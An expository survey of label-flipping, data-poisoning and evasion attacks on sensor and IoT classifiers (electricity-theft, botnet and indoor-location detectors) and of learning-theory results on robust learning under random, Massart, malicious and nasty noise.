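# Adversarial label noise and feature manipulation against classifiers in sensing and Internet-of-Things systems

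## How a sensor-based classifier works and where it can be attacked

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A training algorithm derives the classifier's rule from examples already labeled with their class. Electricity companies, network operators and building managers run classifiers on data from sensors and from the Internet of Things (IoT), which consists of meters, cameras, thermostats and other appliances that exchange data over a network. Much of this equipment is in places its operator cannot watch, such as a customer's house, and people with something to gain can tamper with its output.

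A training example consists of measured values, called features, and a label, which is the class that somebody assigned. An attacker may change either. Label flipping changes training labels but not the measurements, while feature manipulation changes the measured values, either in training or in use. Poisoning attacks the training data and so alters the rule the classifier learns, which can affect inputs that the attacker never touches. Evasion alters an input so that the trained classifier puts it in the wrong class, without changing the rule.

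### Three systems: electricity theft, botnets and indoor location

An electricity-theft detector looks for customers whose meters record less than they consume. The detectors in *SearchFromFree* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2020) take one day of half-hourly readings, 48 numbers in all, and label it normal or malicious. A utility gets real labels by sending a technician to inspect the meter. *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach based on Explainability to Improve NTL Detection* (Coma-Puig and Carmona, 2020) describes a Spanish system whose labelled data held about 10,500 cases of loss and almost 300,000 cases without one. The utility loses revenue when the detector misses a thief, and wastes a technician's visit when it raises a false alarm. *EnThM* (2026) puts American losses at up to $6 billion a year, but that figure is not new. *Large-Scale Detection of Non-Technical Losses in Imbalanced Data Sets* (Glauner,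 Boechat and colleagues, 2016) already cited a range of $1–6 billion, which covered faulty meters and billing errors as well as theft.

A botnet is a set of hijacked devices under one operator's remote control. In 2016 the Mirai botnet used weakly secured IoT devices to launch large denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it fails. A botnet detector tries to identify infected devices from the traffic they send, which it labels benign or malicious. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain that early detectors inspected packet contents, but encryption and the volume of traffic pushed network operators towards flow features. These are summary statistics of a connection, such as its duration or number of bytes. A missed infection leaves the intruder inside the network,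 and a false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

An indoor-location system works out where a phone or robot is when satellite signals do not reach it. *Securing WiFi Fingerprint-based Indoor Localization Systems from Malicious Access Points* (Shifat, Ela and Jahan, 2025) studies a Wi-Fi version, in which a surveyor records the signal strength of every access point at a series of reference points. Each vector of measurements is a fingerprint, labelled with its reference point. A device later sends in its own fingerprint and receives the closest match. There are many classes, and errors differ in size. A result one metre off may not matter, but one on the wrong corridor could send hospital staff away from a patient or a robot into an obstacle.

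### From measurement to decision

The first place an attacker can interfere is the sensor. *Electricity Theft Detection using Machine Learning* (2017) lists manipulated meters, wiring that bypasses the meter, and bribes to meter readers. In the botnet case, the "sensor" records traffic accurately, but the malware's author decides what traffic there is to record. Access points can give false signal strengths because an attacker has jammed, imitated or moved them, or because a component has failed, so strange values alone are not enough to infer an attack.

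The sensor then has to transmit its measurement. Smart meters report over a two-way data link, which gives attackers a route that old mechanical meters lacked. With radio, sensing and transmission are almost the same step, because the signal is the measurement. Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019), in *IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning*, studied such a case, an IoT transmitter that uses a neural network to decide whether a channel is free. Their adversary has no access to the transmitter's inputs or labels and can only choose when to transmit. It can change the device's features by transmitting while the device listens. It can also jam the device's messages, which changes the recorded outcome and therefore the label the device later learns from.

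Software then turns raw data into features. Glauner and colleagues divided the electricity consumed between two meter readings by the number of days between them. Shifat and colleagues rescaled signal strengths from the range −100 to 0 to the range 0.25 to 1, and reserved 0 for "no signal". Someone who controlled this software could give the classifier any input values. Apruzzese and colleagues consider that unrealistic for network detectors, because the attacker would have to break into the detector itself. A realistic attacker has to change the traffic, for instance by programming delays into the malware so that connections last longer, and accept whatever feature values result. Many published attacks instead edit the features directly. As recently as 2026, *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* described practical constraints as often overlooked.

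Technicians label the theft data, and the surveyor labels the location data. For traffic, a company may simply treat its ordinary traffic as benign and buy malicious samples from an outside security feed, in which case an infection that nobody has noticed is labelled benign. Similarly, if a technician overlooks a well-hidden bypass, the thief's readings are recorded as those of an honest customer. Both errors are label noise, the general term for wrong class labels in training data, whether or not anyone tampered with them.

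Training usually takes place on a protected machine at the operator's or a vendor's premises. An insider could alter the data or code there, and an intruder at a vendor could reach every customer of the product. After deployment, how much an attacker can learn about the classifier depends on who sees its outputs. A location system returns its estimate to whoever asks, so an attacker with a phone can collect as many input-output pairs as the service allows. But a network detector sends its alerts to an administrator's console, so the malware's author learns of a detection only indirectly, perhaps when the traffic is blocked.

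Operators retrain classifiers because conditions change, and the inputs a classifier received earlier can become training data for its next version. Coma-Puig and Carmona's system added the results of each inspection campaign to its labelled data. Apruzzese and colleagues note that an intruder inside a company could generate traffic in the hope that it ends up in the next training set, but could not know whether it did without seeing that set. They conclude that reliable access to training data is not very realistic. Their argument concerns a company's protected servers and applies poorly to systems that learn from outsiders' data, such as a location service whose users contribute fingerprints.

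Some IoT systems never gather the training data in one place. In federated learning, a server sends the current model to many devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns only the change to the model's parameters. The server combines these updates, typically by averaging, before the next round. This keeps the data private, but it also prevents the server from inspecting them. An attacker who controls a device can flip the labels on its data and train as instructed, or skip the training and send any update they choose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the American standards institute NIST, uses the term "model poisoning" for direct tampering with the model or its updates, as in the second attack.

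### What the training algorithm guarantees

Learning theory describes training with a few definitions. Inputs x come from a fixed but unknown probability distribution D, and a true rule c gives each input its correct class. The risk of a candidate rule h is the probability that it errs on a fresh input:

R(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D.

Nobody can compute the risk, because D and c are unknown. The training data do allow a substitute, the empirical risk, which is the share of the m training examples on which h disagrees with the recorded label y:

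R̂(h) = (1/m) · (number of i with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ).

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels. A rule can fit its training examples by accident, so engineers measure its errors on separate labelled examples, called the test data.

The standard criterion for how far the chosen rule can be trusted is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An algorithm PAC-learns a class of rules if, for every distribution D, every true rule in the class and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a rule whose risk is at most ε, given enough examples. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that the error parameter ε allows for rare inputs that no reasonable sample would contain,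 while the confidence parameter δ allows for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample.

A short calculation shows how many examples are enough when the algorithm chooses from a finite set H of rules. For a single rule, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that empirical risk and true risk differ by ξ or more; it is at most 2·exp(−2mξ²). The probability that this happens to any rule in H is at most |H| times as large. Now set ξ = ε/2 and suppose that no rule strays that far. The ERM rule's true risk is then less than ε/2 above its empirical risk, its empirical risk is no higher than that of the best rule in H, and the best rule's empirical risk is less than ε/2 above its true risk. So the ERM rule comes within ε of the best. Solving for m gives

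m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2|H|/δ).

With 1,000 candidate rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 9,800 examples suffice.

The calculation assumes that the training labels are correct, that the training inputs come from D, and that the inputs in use also come from D. Poisoning violates one or both of the first two assumptions, and evasion violates the third. When some labels are false, ERM still finds the rule that agrees best with the data, but that agreement no longer measures correctness. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, therefore calls the error measured on such data a "disagreement rate" and uses "risk" only for honest examples.

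These conditions can fail in real systems even without an adversary. Coma-Puig and Carmona found that repeat offenders were over-represented among their inspected customers, while regions where the company had run few campaigns were under-represented. Even a large sample like this supports conclusions only about the customers the company chose to visit.

### Counting errors

Risk weights all errors equally, which is misleading when one class is rare. Glauner and colleagues give the example of 990 honest customers and 10 cases of loss, where a program that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time but detects none of the losses. Two separate rates avoid this problem. The detection rate is the share of truly malicious cases that the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

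In their own early test on Brazilian data, where 5% of customers had a loss, a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest margin it can find, had a detection rate of 74% and a false-alarm rate of 64%. Out of 1,000 customers, it would find 37 of the 50 losses and send technicians to 608 of the 950 others, so about one visit in 17 would find a loss, compared with one in 20 for random visits. A tuned system of hand-written rules had a detection rate of only 23%, but its false-alarm rate was 13%, so about one visit in 12 would find a loss. The better choice depends on how much a visit and a missed theft cost.

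For location systems the usual measure is the mean distance between the estimated and the true position.

The attack success rate is the share of attack inputs that get the result the attacker wanted. For evasion this normally means malicious inputs that the classifier passes as harmless, and some papers call it the evasion rate. It should be compared with the share of unaltered attacks that the detector misses. If that share is already 40%, a success rate of 40% shows no benefit from altering the attacks. The rate also depends heavily on the detector. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) compares attacks on the sensor readings from which grid operators estimate the state of the network. In one scenario an older attack got past a conventional statistical check 95.8% of the time, but past machine-learning detectors only 11.7%.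 The rate also does not measure what the attacker gained. Li and colleagues point out that a thief who under-reports consumption by one part in 100,000 will almost certainly go undetected but will save almost nothing.

### Describing an adversary

A claim that a classifier is secure or broken means little unless it specifies the opponent's goal, knowledge, access and budget.

Vassilev and colleagues divide attackers' goals into violating integrity (making the system give the answer the attacker wants), breaking availability (making it useless to everyone) and compromising privacy. For example, a thief who wants a low bill has an integrity goal, while someone who poisons the theft detector until it flags half the city has an availability goal.

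A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, a black-box attacker has no access to its internals, and some attackers have partial knowledge. White-box tests are useful even where no real attacker would know so much, because they show how much harm an attack could do. The term black-box covers attackers with quite different means. Some submit inputs to the target model and observe its outputs. Others never contact it and instead train a substitute model, hoping that inputs that fool the substitute will also fool the target. Li and colleagues used a substitute model, but drew the attacker's and the utility's training data from the same pool of Irish households, with some records in common. A real thief's data would probably match the utility's less closely.

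Access means the points in the chain that the adversary can reach. Apruzzese and colleagues judge that the most realistic attacker of a network detector changes real traffic, can guess some of the features, gets no feedback and cannot access the training data. Few of the attacks they surveyed, up to March 2021, fitted that description.

The adversary's budget is how much it may change. In training, this is usually the noise rate η, the fraction of examples that are, or may be, corrupted. The formal models differ in whether chance or the adversary picks those examples, and in whether only labels or whole examples can change. Once the classifier is in use, the budget may be a number of compromised sensors or a maximum change to each value. Research on images made small changes the norm because a person might notice large ones. That limit makes little sense for a thief altering meter readings,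 who wants the lowest total that still passes as normal and only has to avoid negative readings. For malware, the constraint is that the altered traffic must still do its job.

The table takes one black-box adversary, who controls a single device and wants an error in their own favour, through the three systems.

| | Theft detector | Botnet detector | Indoor-location system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Customer with a tampered meter | Operator of malware on an infected device | Owner of a rogue access point |
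| Goal | Theft passes as normal use | Malicious traffic passes as benign | A device appears in the wrong place |
| Knowledge | Old or public consumption data | A guess at the flow features | Local signals and answers to their own queries |
| Access in training | False readings that an inspector labels normal | Traffic that may enter the retraining set | False signals during a survey or update |
| Access in use | The readings the meter reports | Timing and volume of the malware's traffic | Strength of their own signal |
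| Limit | No negative readings, and the bill must fall | The malware must keep working | Other access points stay honest |

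## When only the labels are corrupted

When the measurements in the training data are genuine and only some of the labels are wrong, the harm depends more on how the wrong labels were chosen than on how many there are. A utility can train a good theft detector on records with a fifth of the labels wrong, if the errors are random and there are enough records. An attacker who chooses which labels to change may need only one in a hundred to make the detector miss a whole type of theft.

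### Who picks the example, and who picks the flip

Learning theorists use four standard models of label noise for problems with two classes, where a wrong label is always the other label. In random classification noise, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed in 1988, every example's label flips with the same probability η, below 1/2. A clerk who mistypes one inspection result in twenty produces roughly this kind of noise.

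Massart noise lets the probability of a flipped label vary from input to input, as long as it never exceeds a bound η below 1/2. It suits data whose labellers find some cases harder than others. Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, point out that it amounts to letting an oblivious adversary, one who cannot react to the rest of the sample, control a random fraction η of the labels.

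Malicious classification noise drops that condition. Each example is still selected at random with probability η, but the adversary then decides whether to flip its label, and may base the decision on all the examples and flips so far. A bribed technician could do this if the utility sent him to a random fifth of its customers. In adversarial label noise, the adversary also chooses which examples to corrupt, up to a fraction η of the data. An intruder who can edit a limited number of entries in the inspection database could do this.

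| Model | Who chooses the example | Who chooses the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance, with the same probability for every example | Nobody: every selected label flips |
| Massart noise | Chance, with a probability that depends on the input | Nobody: every selected label flips |
| Malicious classification noise | Chance, with the same probability for every example | The adversary, who may hold back |
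| Adversarial label noise | The adversary, within a budget | The adversary |

Diochnos separates the bottom row from those above it by distinguishing poisoning from noise. He calls corruption noise when it happens as the data are generated and a random process decides where the adversary gets an opportunity. This adversary has no budget and cannot save an unused opportunity for later. In poisoning, the adversary has a budget from the start and chooses which targets to spend it on. Malicious classification noise is therefore noise, even though it involves an adversary, while adversarial label noise is poisoning, despite its name. This definition of poisoning is narrower than usual, but whatever the terms, the two kinds of adversary differ in what they can do to ERM, which picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with the training data.

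### Why random flips leave the ranking alone

Take a rule h with true risk R(h) and flip each label with probability η. The rule can disagree with a recorded label in two ways. Either h is wrong and the label is right, which has probability (1 − η)·R(h), or h is right and the label is false, which has probability η·(1 − R(h)). Adding the two gives the disagreement rate:

disagreement(h) = η + (1 − 2η)·R(h).

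Because η is below 1/2, the factor 1 − 2η is positive, so a rule with lower true risk always disagrees with the recorded labels less often. At η = 20%, rules with true risks of 2% and 10% disagree with the recorded labels 21.2% and 26% of the time. The gap between them shrinks from 8 percentage points to 4.8.

A smaller lead takes more data to detect. If the class H contains the true rule, the number of examples that suffices for a risk below ε becomes

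m ≥ 2 / (ε²·(1 − 2η)²) · ln(2|H|/δ).

With the same 1,000 candidate rules, ε and δ as before, the number of examples needed rises from 9,800 to about 27,000 at 20% noise and 244,000 at 40%. The engineer does not have to know η exactly, because the formula works with any upper bound on η below 1/2. The engineer can also estimate η from the data. The true rule has zero risk, so its disagreement rate is η, and the lowest disagreement rate that training finds on a large sample will be close to η.

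Under Massart noise, the true rule still has the lowest disagreement rate with the labels, because an error on any input x adds 1 − 2η(x) to that rate, which is positive. But the noise can change the order of imperfect rules. Suppose one rule errs on 10% of inputs, all with labels that are always correct, and another errs on 15%, all with labels that are false 40% of the time. The worse rule's errors add only 3 points to its disagreement rate, compared with 10 for the better rule.

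For ERM, malicious classification noise requires no more examples than random noise, even though an adversary decides each flip. Diochnos gives a proof that goes back to Robert Sloan. If the adversary flips every label it can, the data look exactly like data with random noise, and on a large enough sample the true rule has fewer disagreements with the labels than any rule whose risk is ε or more. If the adversary instead leaves some of those labels correct, each one removes a disagreement from the true rule's count. A bad rule that agrees with the true rule on that input also loses one disagreement, while a bad rule that differs there gains one. The true rule's lead therefore stays the same or grows by two, so the adversary does the most damage by flipping every label it can, which is equivalent to random noise.

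### What 101 chosen flips can do

The effect of label noise changes when an adversary chooses which examples to mislabel. Suppose a utility has 10,000 labelled records. Its classifier divides feature space into regions and gives each region the majority label of its records. One region holds 200 records, all thefts.

With random noise at 20%, about 40 of the 200 labels flip and 160 remain "theft". More than 100 would have to flip to change the majority, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of that is below one in a thousand trillion. A bribed technician who handles a random fifth of the visits does no better, because only about 40 of those visits fall in this region. An intruder who can edit the database flips 101 labels in the region and leaves the rest of the data unchanged. The majority there is now "honest", by 101 to 99, so the classifier will label every future thief whose readings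 fall in that region as honest.

In this example, random noise falsified about 2,000 labels without changing the classifier, while the intruder changed the classifier by falsifying about a twentieth as many. The poisoned data also look cleaner, because the classifier's predictions differ from only 99 of the recorded labels after the attack, compared with about 2,000 under random noise. An engineer who used the disagreement rate to estimate the noise would therefore conclude that the poisoned labels were 99% reliable.

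The region holds 2% of the records, and the attack flipped 1.01% of the labels, just over half as many. Diochnos's general counterexample has the same ratio. His inputs are strings of n binary features, all equally likely, and the candidate rules depend only on how many features equal 1, so ERM takes a separate majority vote for each possible count. The adversary, with a budget slightly above ε/2, chooses counts that together make up just over a share ε of the inputs and flips a bare majority of the labels at each. Every rule that ERM can now select is wrong on all of those inputs, so its risk is at least ε. The construction needs a large sample and enough features that no single count has much of the probability, since otherwise the adversary might have to exceed the budget. For ε = 10% and a budget of 5.5%, 10,000 features are enough. More data do not help the learner, whereas under malicious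 classification noise ERM can reach the same ε even at a noise rate of 40%, given enough examples.

Flips chosen by an adversary cannot harm ERM much more than this when the class contains the true rule. If the adversary flips a share b of the labels, the true rule disagrees with a share b of the training labels. The rule ERM selects disagrees with no more than that, so the two rules differ on at most a share 2b of the training inputs. The inputs are genuine, so on a large sample the selected rule's risk is at most slightly above 2b.

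A limit of 2% on the extra error from 1% of flips is too loose to protect a rare class. Losses made up about 3.4% of the Spanish data of Coma-Puig and Carmona, so by flipping the labels of just over half of them, or 1.7% of the data, an adversary could in principle produce a classifier that never raises an alarm. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Conditional Classification with Halfspaces* (Huang and Juba, 2025) makes the matching theoretical point that error rates can be so uneven between classes that a guarantee on total error may imply no guarantee for one class.

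### Why finding the best halfspace is hard

The results on ERM concern how many examples are needed, and assume that a computer can find the rule with the fewest disagreements. This is easy when the rule is a majority vote in each region. For many other classes the search is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists think none exists. Diochnos proves that the search is NP-hard for rules of the form "raise an alarm if all the features in a certain set are present". He also warns against concluding too much from this, because under random noise an algorithm can learn such rules efficiently without minimising disagreements. The algorithm estimates from the whole sample which features would cause errors if the rule required them, and leaves those out.

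Much of the research concerns halfspaces. A halfspace gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values and decides by which side of a threshold the sum falls on. The usual goal is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about where the labels come from. Let opt be the lowest error that any halfspace f achieves on the recorded labels:

opt = min over f of Pr[f(x) ≠ y].

An agnostic learner receives examples drawn independently from one joint distribution of inputs and labels. With high probability, it must output a rule whose error on those labels is at most opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error of any halfspace. Adversarial label noise fits this setting. If an adversary falsifies a fraction η of the labels that some halfspace assigned, that halfspace has error η on the recorded labels, so opt is at most η. The learner's rule then disagrees with the recorded labels at most η + ε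 of the time, and with the true labels at most 2η + ε.

With clean labels, each example is a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming solves them quickly. A few false labels can make the inequalities contradict one another. The learner then has to choose which ones to drop, and the number of possible choices grows exponentially with the number of examples. That alone doesn't rule out a fast algorithm, but *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Kou and Meka, 2025) cites two proofs from 2009, one for continuous features and one for binary features, that even doing slightly better than guessing is NP-hard when the inputs may follow any distribution.

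Halfspaces can be learned efficiently when the label noise is milder. In 1996, Avrim Blum and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for random classification noise. Whether one existed for Massart noise with arbitrary inputs remained open until 2019, when Ilias Diakonikolas, Themis Gouleakis and Christos Tzamos gave an algorithm with a weaker guarantee than opt + ε.

### Assumptions that make it feasible

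To cope with adversarial flips, theorists restrict the inputs instead, most commonly by assuming that the features follow a standard Gaussian distribution. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) summarises the known results under this assumption. Reaching an error of opt + ε takes roughly d^(1/ε²) steps for d features, and lower bounds for a broad family of algorithms make a real improvement unlikely. Ignoring constants, a detector that reads 48 half-hourly values and aims for ε = 0.1 would need 48^100 steps, or about 10^168. The paper adds that the hard cases are ones that look the same as purely random labels. A learner that accepts an error of some constant multiple of opt can finish in polynomial time.

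The weaker guarantee also holds for log-concave distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian. These distributions have a single peak and thin tails, and they spread their probability evenly enough that a thin slice around any plane contains little of it. An algorithm can therefore start with a rough plane and improve it by focusing on nearby examples.

This method fails on binary features, such as whether a connection used a certain protocol. Suppose each feature is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a halfspace depends only on the sum of two of them. That sum is exactly zero for half of all inputs, which therefore lie on the plane itself. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, got around this problem for inputs in which all combinations of binary values are equally likely. Their algorithm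 first identifies the few features with the most influence. If the others all have small weights of similar size, their sum is almost Gaussian, and the algorithm can treat it as random noise while it learns the large weights. If the others hardly matter, linear programming on the influential features is enough.

The running time is polynomial in both d and 1/ε, whereas the fastest earlier method with a comparable guarantee took time exponential in a power of 1/ε. The error guarantee, a constant times opt^(1/25), plus ε, is of little practical use so far. Even if the constant is 1, an opt of 1% gives a bound of 83%, which is worse than guessing, and opt would have to be 10⁻²⁵ to bring the bound down to 10%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say it may be possible to improve the exponent.

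Kou and Meka allow a much wider range of binary inputs, including correlated ones, as long as extreme values are rare enough. In exchange, they compare their learner with a weaker standard, the best halfspace after a random process has flipped each input bit with probability σ. The learner therefore does not have to match a halfspace whose success depends on the exact value of every bit. Its running time is polynomial in the number of features for fixed σ and ε, but the exponent grows as either shrinks.

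Other work keeps the milder Massart noise but assumes a margin, so that no input lies within distance γ of the true plane when inputs are scaled to length at most 1. Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed that 1/(γ²ε²) examples then suffice, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best known methods under random noise. The best earlier polynomial-time method that also output a halfspace needed about 1/(γ⁴ε³). The new algorithm processes one example at a time and shifts the weights towards its label, with examples near the current plane counting for more. The shift is proportional to 1 − η if the current rule misclassifies the example and to η if it classifies it correctly. The two kinds of shift balance on average when the rule errs at rate η, and the shifts from mistakes dominate when it errs more often.

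The resulting rule has an error of at most η + ε on the recorded labels, where η is the highest noise rate anywhere. If 30% of labels are false in one small region and labels are reliable elsewhere, for an average of 2%, the true halfspace has an error of 2%, but the rule's error is only guaranteed to be at most 30% + ε. There is strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm of this kind can close the gap.

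Zeng and Shen (2026), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, study halfspaces in which only s of the d features have nonzero weight. They assume a margin and inputs drawn from a log-concave distribution or a mixture of up to 64 such distributions. Their theorem covers malicious noise, where the adversary may replace whole examples, and they remark that a simpler version of the algorithm handles adversarial label noise. The method works because, under these assumptions, most examples have many uncorrupted neighbours, which outweigh the corrupted ones during training.

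In earlier work on sparse halfspaces, the tolerable noise rate shrank along with the target error ε. Here it stays constant, but the theorem sets it at 2⁻²⁸, or one corrupted example in 268 million. At that rate, a data set of a million records would probably contain none. Zeng and Shen say that more careful analysis would raise the limit to 2⁻⁹ divided by the square of the number of groups, which is one in 512 for a single group and one in about two million for 64. The number of examples needed grows with s²·log⁵ d, and for 10,000 features log⁵ d alone is about 66,000. Earlier algorithms that tolerate a constant noise rate need a number of examples at least proportional to d. Ignoring constants, the new algorithm therefore needs less data only when there are far more features than a meter or a flow record supplies.

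### Checking the assumptions, and where sensor data break them

An operator who relies on such a theorem wants to know whether the training data satisfy its conditions. Goel and colleagues built an algorithm that either rejects the data or returns a halfspace with a guarantee that its error is at most opt + ε. It accepts with high probability when the inputs are Gaussian and the labels come from a halfspace with Massart noise. If it accepts, the guarantee holds even for data that violate those conditions. The algorithm cuts the space into strips parallel to a candidate plane and compares simple averages in each strip with the values a Gaussian would give.

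It runs in polynomial time as long as the noise rate stays a fixed distance below 1/2. If the rate may reach 1/2, Goel and colleagues prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that no such test can run in polynomial time. If the test rejects, the operator has only the slow general algorithm, or none. Even an acceptance is limited, because opt is defined on the recorded labels. If an adversary has flipped labels so that a different halfspace fits them well, the test can accept that halfspace.

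Meter readings and network traffic probably fail many of these conditions. Electricity consumption cannot be negative, and an empty house can produce long runs of near-zero readings. Byte counts per connection can span many orders of magnitude, with far more extreme values than a log-concave distribution allows. Shifat and colleagues' rescaled signal strengths have a gap between "no signal" and the weakest signal. Because a device's protocol restricts the ports it is likely to contact, binary traffic features tend to depend on one another, and their combinations are not equally likely. Location systems also have many classes, and results for two classes do not automatically apply to them.

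The assumption that a margin exists is doubtful wherever the people the classifier is meant to catch can adjust their own measurements. A thief who under-reports very slightly produces readings almost identical to an honest customer's, so no plane can keep a fixed distance from both.

The assumptions about labels can also fail. Technicians are more likely to miss a theft than to falsely report one, so the two classes have different noise rates. Diochnos describes a model of this, class-conditional noise, in which one rate can exceed 1/2 as long as the two rates sum to less than 1. But for a well-hidden bypass, or an infection missing from every security feed, nearly every label may be wrong. That violates the Massart condition for those inputs, and a larger sample will only reinforce the error.

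Label errors also occur in groups. If a utility trains on single days of readings and labels them by customer, one overlooked thief adds up to 365 false labels a year. Similarly, one undetected infection puts all of a device's traffic in the benign class. Random, Massart and malicious classification noise all assume that chance determines independently for each example whether its label can be corrupted. If the 200 records in the example above were 200 days from the same house, one missed meter bypass would reverse the region's label without any adversary.

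## When whole training examples are replaced

Some adversaries can do more than change labels. One who controls a sensor can make it report inputs that never occurred, and one who controls the database can also remove genuine records. The two main models of such adversaries in learning theory differ in whether the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt.

In malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985, chance determines which examples are replaced. Each example is genuine with probability 1 − η, and otherwise the adversary supplies any input with any label. The adversary knows the true rule and the state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. In nasty noise, which Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, the adversary sees the whole sample with its correct labels, then chooses a fraction η of the examples and replaces them with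 any inputs and labels.

Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, attributes the nasty adversary's extra power to its ability to choose which genuine examples to erase. Malicious noise also replaces genuine examples, but these are selected at random, so the rest are still a fair sample.

In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 records are thefts in one region of feature space. With malicious noise at a rate of 2%, the adversary can supply about 200 false records, all in this region and all labelled honest. About 196 of the thefts survive, so the false records slightly outnumber them. A nasty adversary can overwrite 101 of the thefts themselves with such records, leaving 99 thefts, so it needs a rate of only 1.01%.

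Malicious noise is the closer match for hijacked sensors. An attacker who controls 5% of the devices that supply a training set decides what those devices report, but cannot see or delete the other devices' reports. The match is imperfect because one hijacked meter supplies many examples, while in the model each example is corrupted independently. If the hijacked devices are the only ones in a certain building, the attacker has also effectively erased the genuine data from that building, so nasty noise is the safer assumption. Nasty noise is also the right model for a breached database, where an intruder can read every record before deciding which ones to overwrite.

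### A limit on every algorithm

Under malicious classification noise, where the adversary may change only labels, ERM can reach any target error at any noise rate below 1/2. But Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that under malicious noise, where the adversary may replace whole examples, no algorithm can guarantee a risk below ε if the noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or more. Diochnos gives a short version of the proof.

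Suppose there are two candidate rules, c₁ and c₂, and two inputs, u and v. The input u is an ordinary day's consumption, which both rules label honest. The input v is a day without any consumption, which c₁ labels theft and c₂ labels honest. The inputs u and v occur with probabilities 1 − ε and ε, where ε is below 1/2. A classifier that is wrong about either input has a risk of at least ε, so the learner has to find the correct label of v to get a risk below ε. Whenever the adversary can supply an example, it chooses v with the wrong label. The learner then receives the following mixture.

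| Example | Probability | At ε = 0.05 and η = 4.76% |
|---|---|---|
| u, labelled honest | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | 90.48% |
| v, with the correct label | (1 − η)ε | 4.76% |
| v, with the wrong label | η | 4.76% |

The two labels of v are equally common when (1 − η)ε = η, which gives

η = ε/(1 + ε).

At this noise rate, the data have the same distribution whether c₁ or c₂ is true. An algorithm that labels v "theft" with high probability when c₁ is true will therefore do so just as often when c₂ is true, however much data it has. At a higher noise rate, the adversary can create the same distribution by supplying genuine examples whenever it does not need to corrupt one. For a target error of 5%, the limit on the noise rate is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

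The proof needs only two rules that agree on one input and differ on another, and almost every useful class contains such a pair. But it also depends on the choice of distribution. Zeng and Shen could tolerate a constant noise rate, however small the target error was, because their assumptions exclude rare inputs with no similar inputs around them, such as v.

The counting argument for flipped labels also bounds ERM's risk here, if the class contains the true rule and the sample is large. ERM's rule again disagrees with at most ηm of the m training examples, so it errs on at most ηm of the genuine examples that remain. Under malicious noise, about (1 − η)m genuine examples remain and they are a random sample, so the risk is at most about η/(1 − η). Under nasty noise, the rule may also be wrong on all ηm examples that the adversary erased, which gives up to 2ηm errors on the original m examples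 and a risk of up to about 2η.

At η = 0.05, the two values are 5.3% and 10%. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, cite earlier proofs that, for almost any class, no deterministic rule can guarantee a lower error. Rules that make random choices can do better. In the example with two inputs, a classifier that tosses a coin whenever it sees v has an expected error of ε/2, whichever rule is true.

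An adversary who flips 5% of the labels can already push ERM's error to about 10%. Letting the adversary invent inputs as well therefore does not worsen ERM's worst case, but it greatly harms the faster methods that engineers use instead.

Learning also takes far more data when the noise rate is close to the limit of ε/(1 + ε). Let Δ be the gap between the noise rate and this limit, and let d be the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For halfspaces, d is one more than the number of features. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that when Δ is small compared with ε, ERM can need at least about dε/Δ² examples, so halving Δ quadruples this minimum.

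### Reaching the limit efficiently

These results ignore computing time, and researchers took decades to find a fast algorithm for halfspaces that comes close to the limit. Kearns and Li showed how to tolerate a noise rate of order ε/d, where d is the number of features, without any assumption about the inputs. For 48 half-hourly readings and ε = 0.05, that is about 0.1%, ignoring constants. In 2017, Pranjal Awasthi, Maria-Florina Balcan and Philip Long raised the tolerable rate to a constant multiple of ε for log-concave inputs. Shen later proved that their algorithm needs only about d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors.

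Like the methods for label noise, the algorithm improves a rough plane in phases by focusing on inputs near it. To limit the effect of false examples, it gives every input in a narrow band around the current plane a weight between 0 and 1. It chooses these weights so that the weighted inputs do not spread too far in any direction close to the plane's own. False examples that could tilt the plane a long way would have to stand out in such a direction, so they receive low weights. The algorithm then fits a new plane to the weighted examples and starts the next phase with a band about half as wide.

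Shen extended the result to nasty noise, provided the learner can request a fresh sample for each phase. A utility that trains on one stored database does not meet that condition.

### How much harder nasty noise is

Every guarantee against nasty noise also holds against malicious noise at the same rate. Blanc and colleagues asked whether the converse holds for efficient algorithms, those that run in time polynomial in the number of features and the other parameters. The answer depends on the algorithm's assumptions about the inputs.

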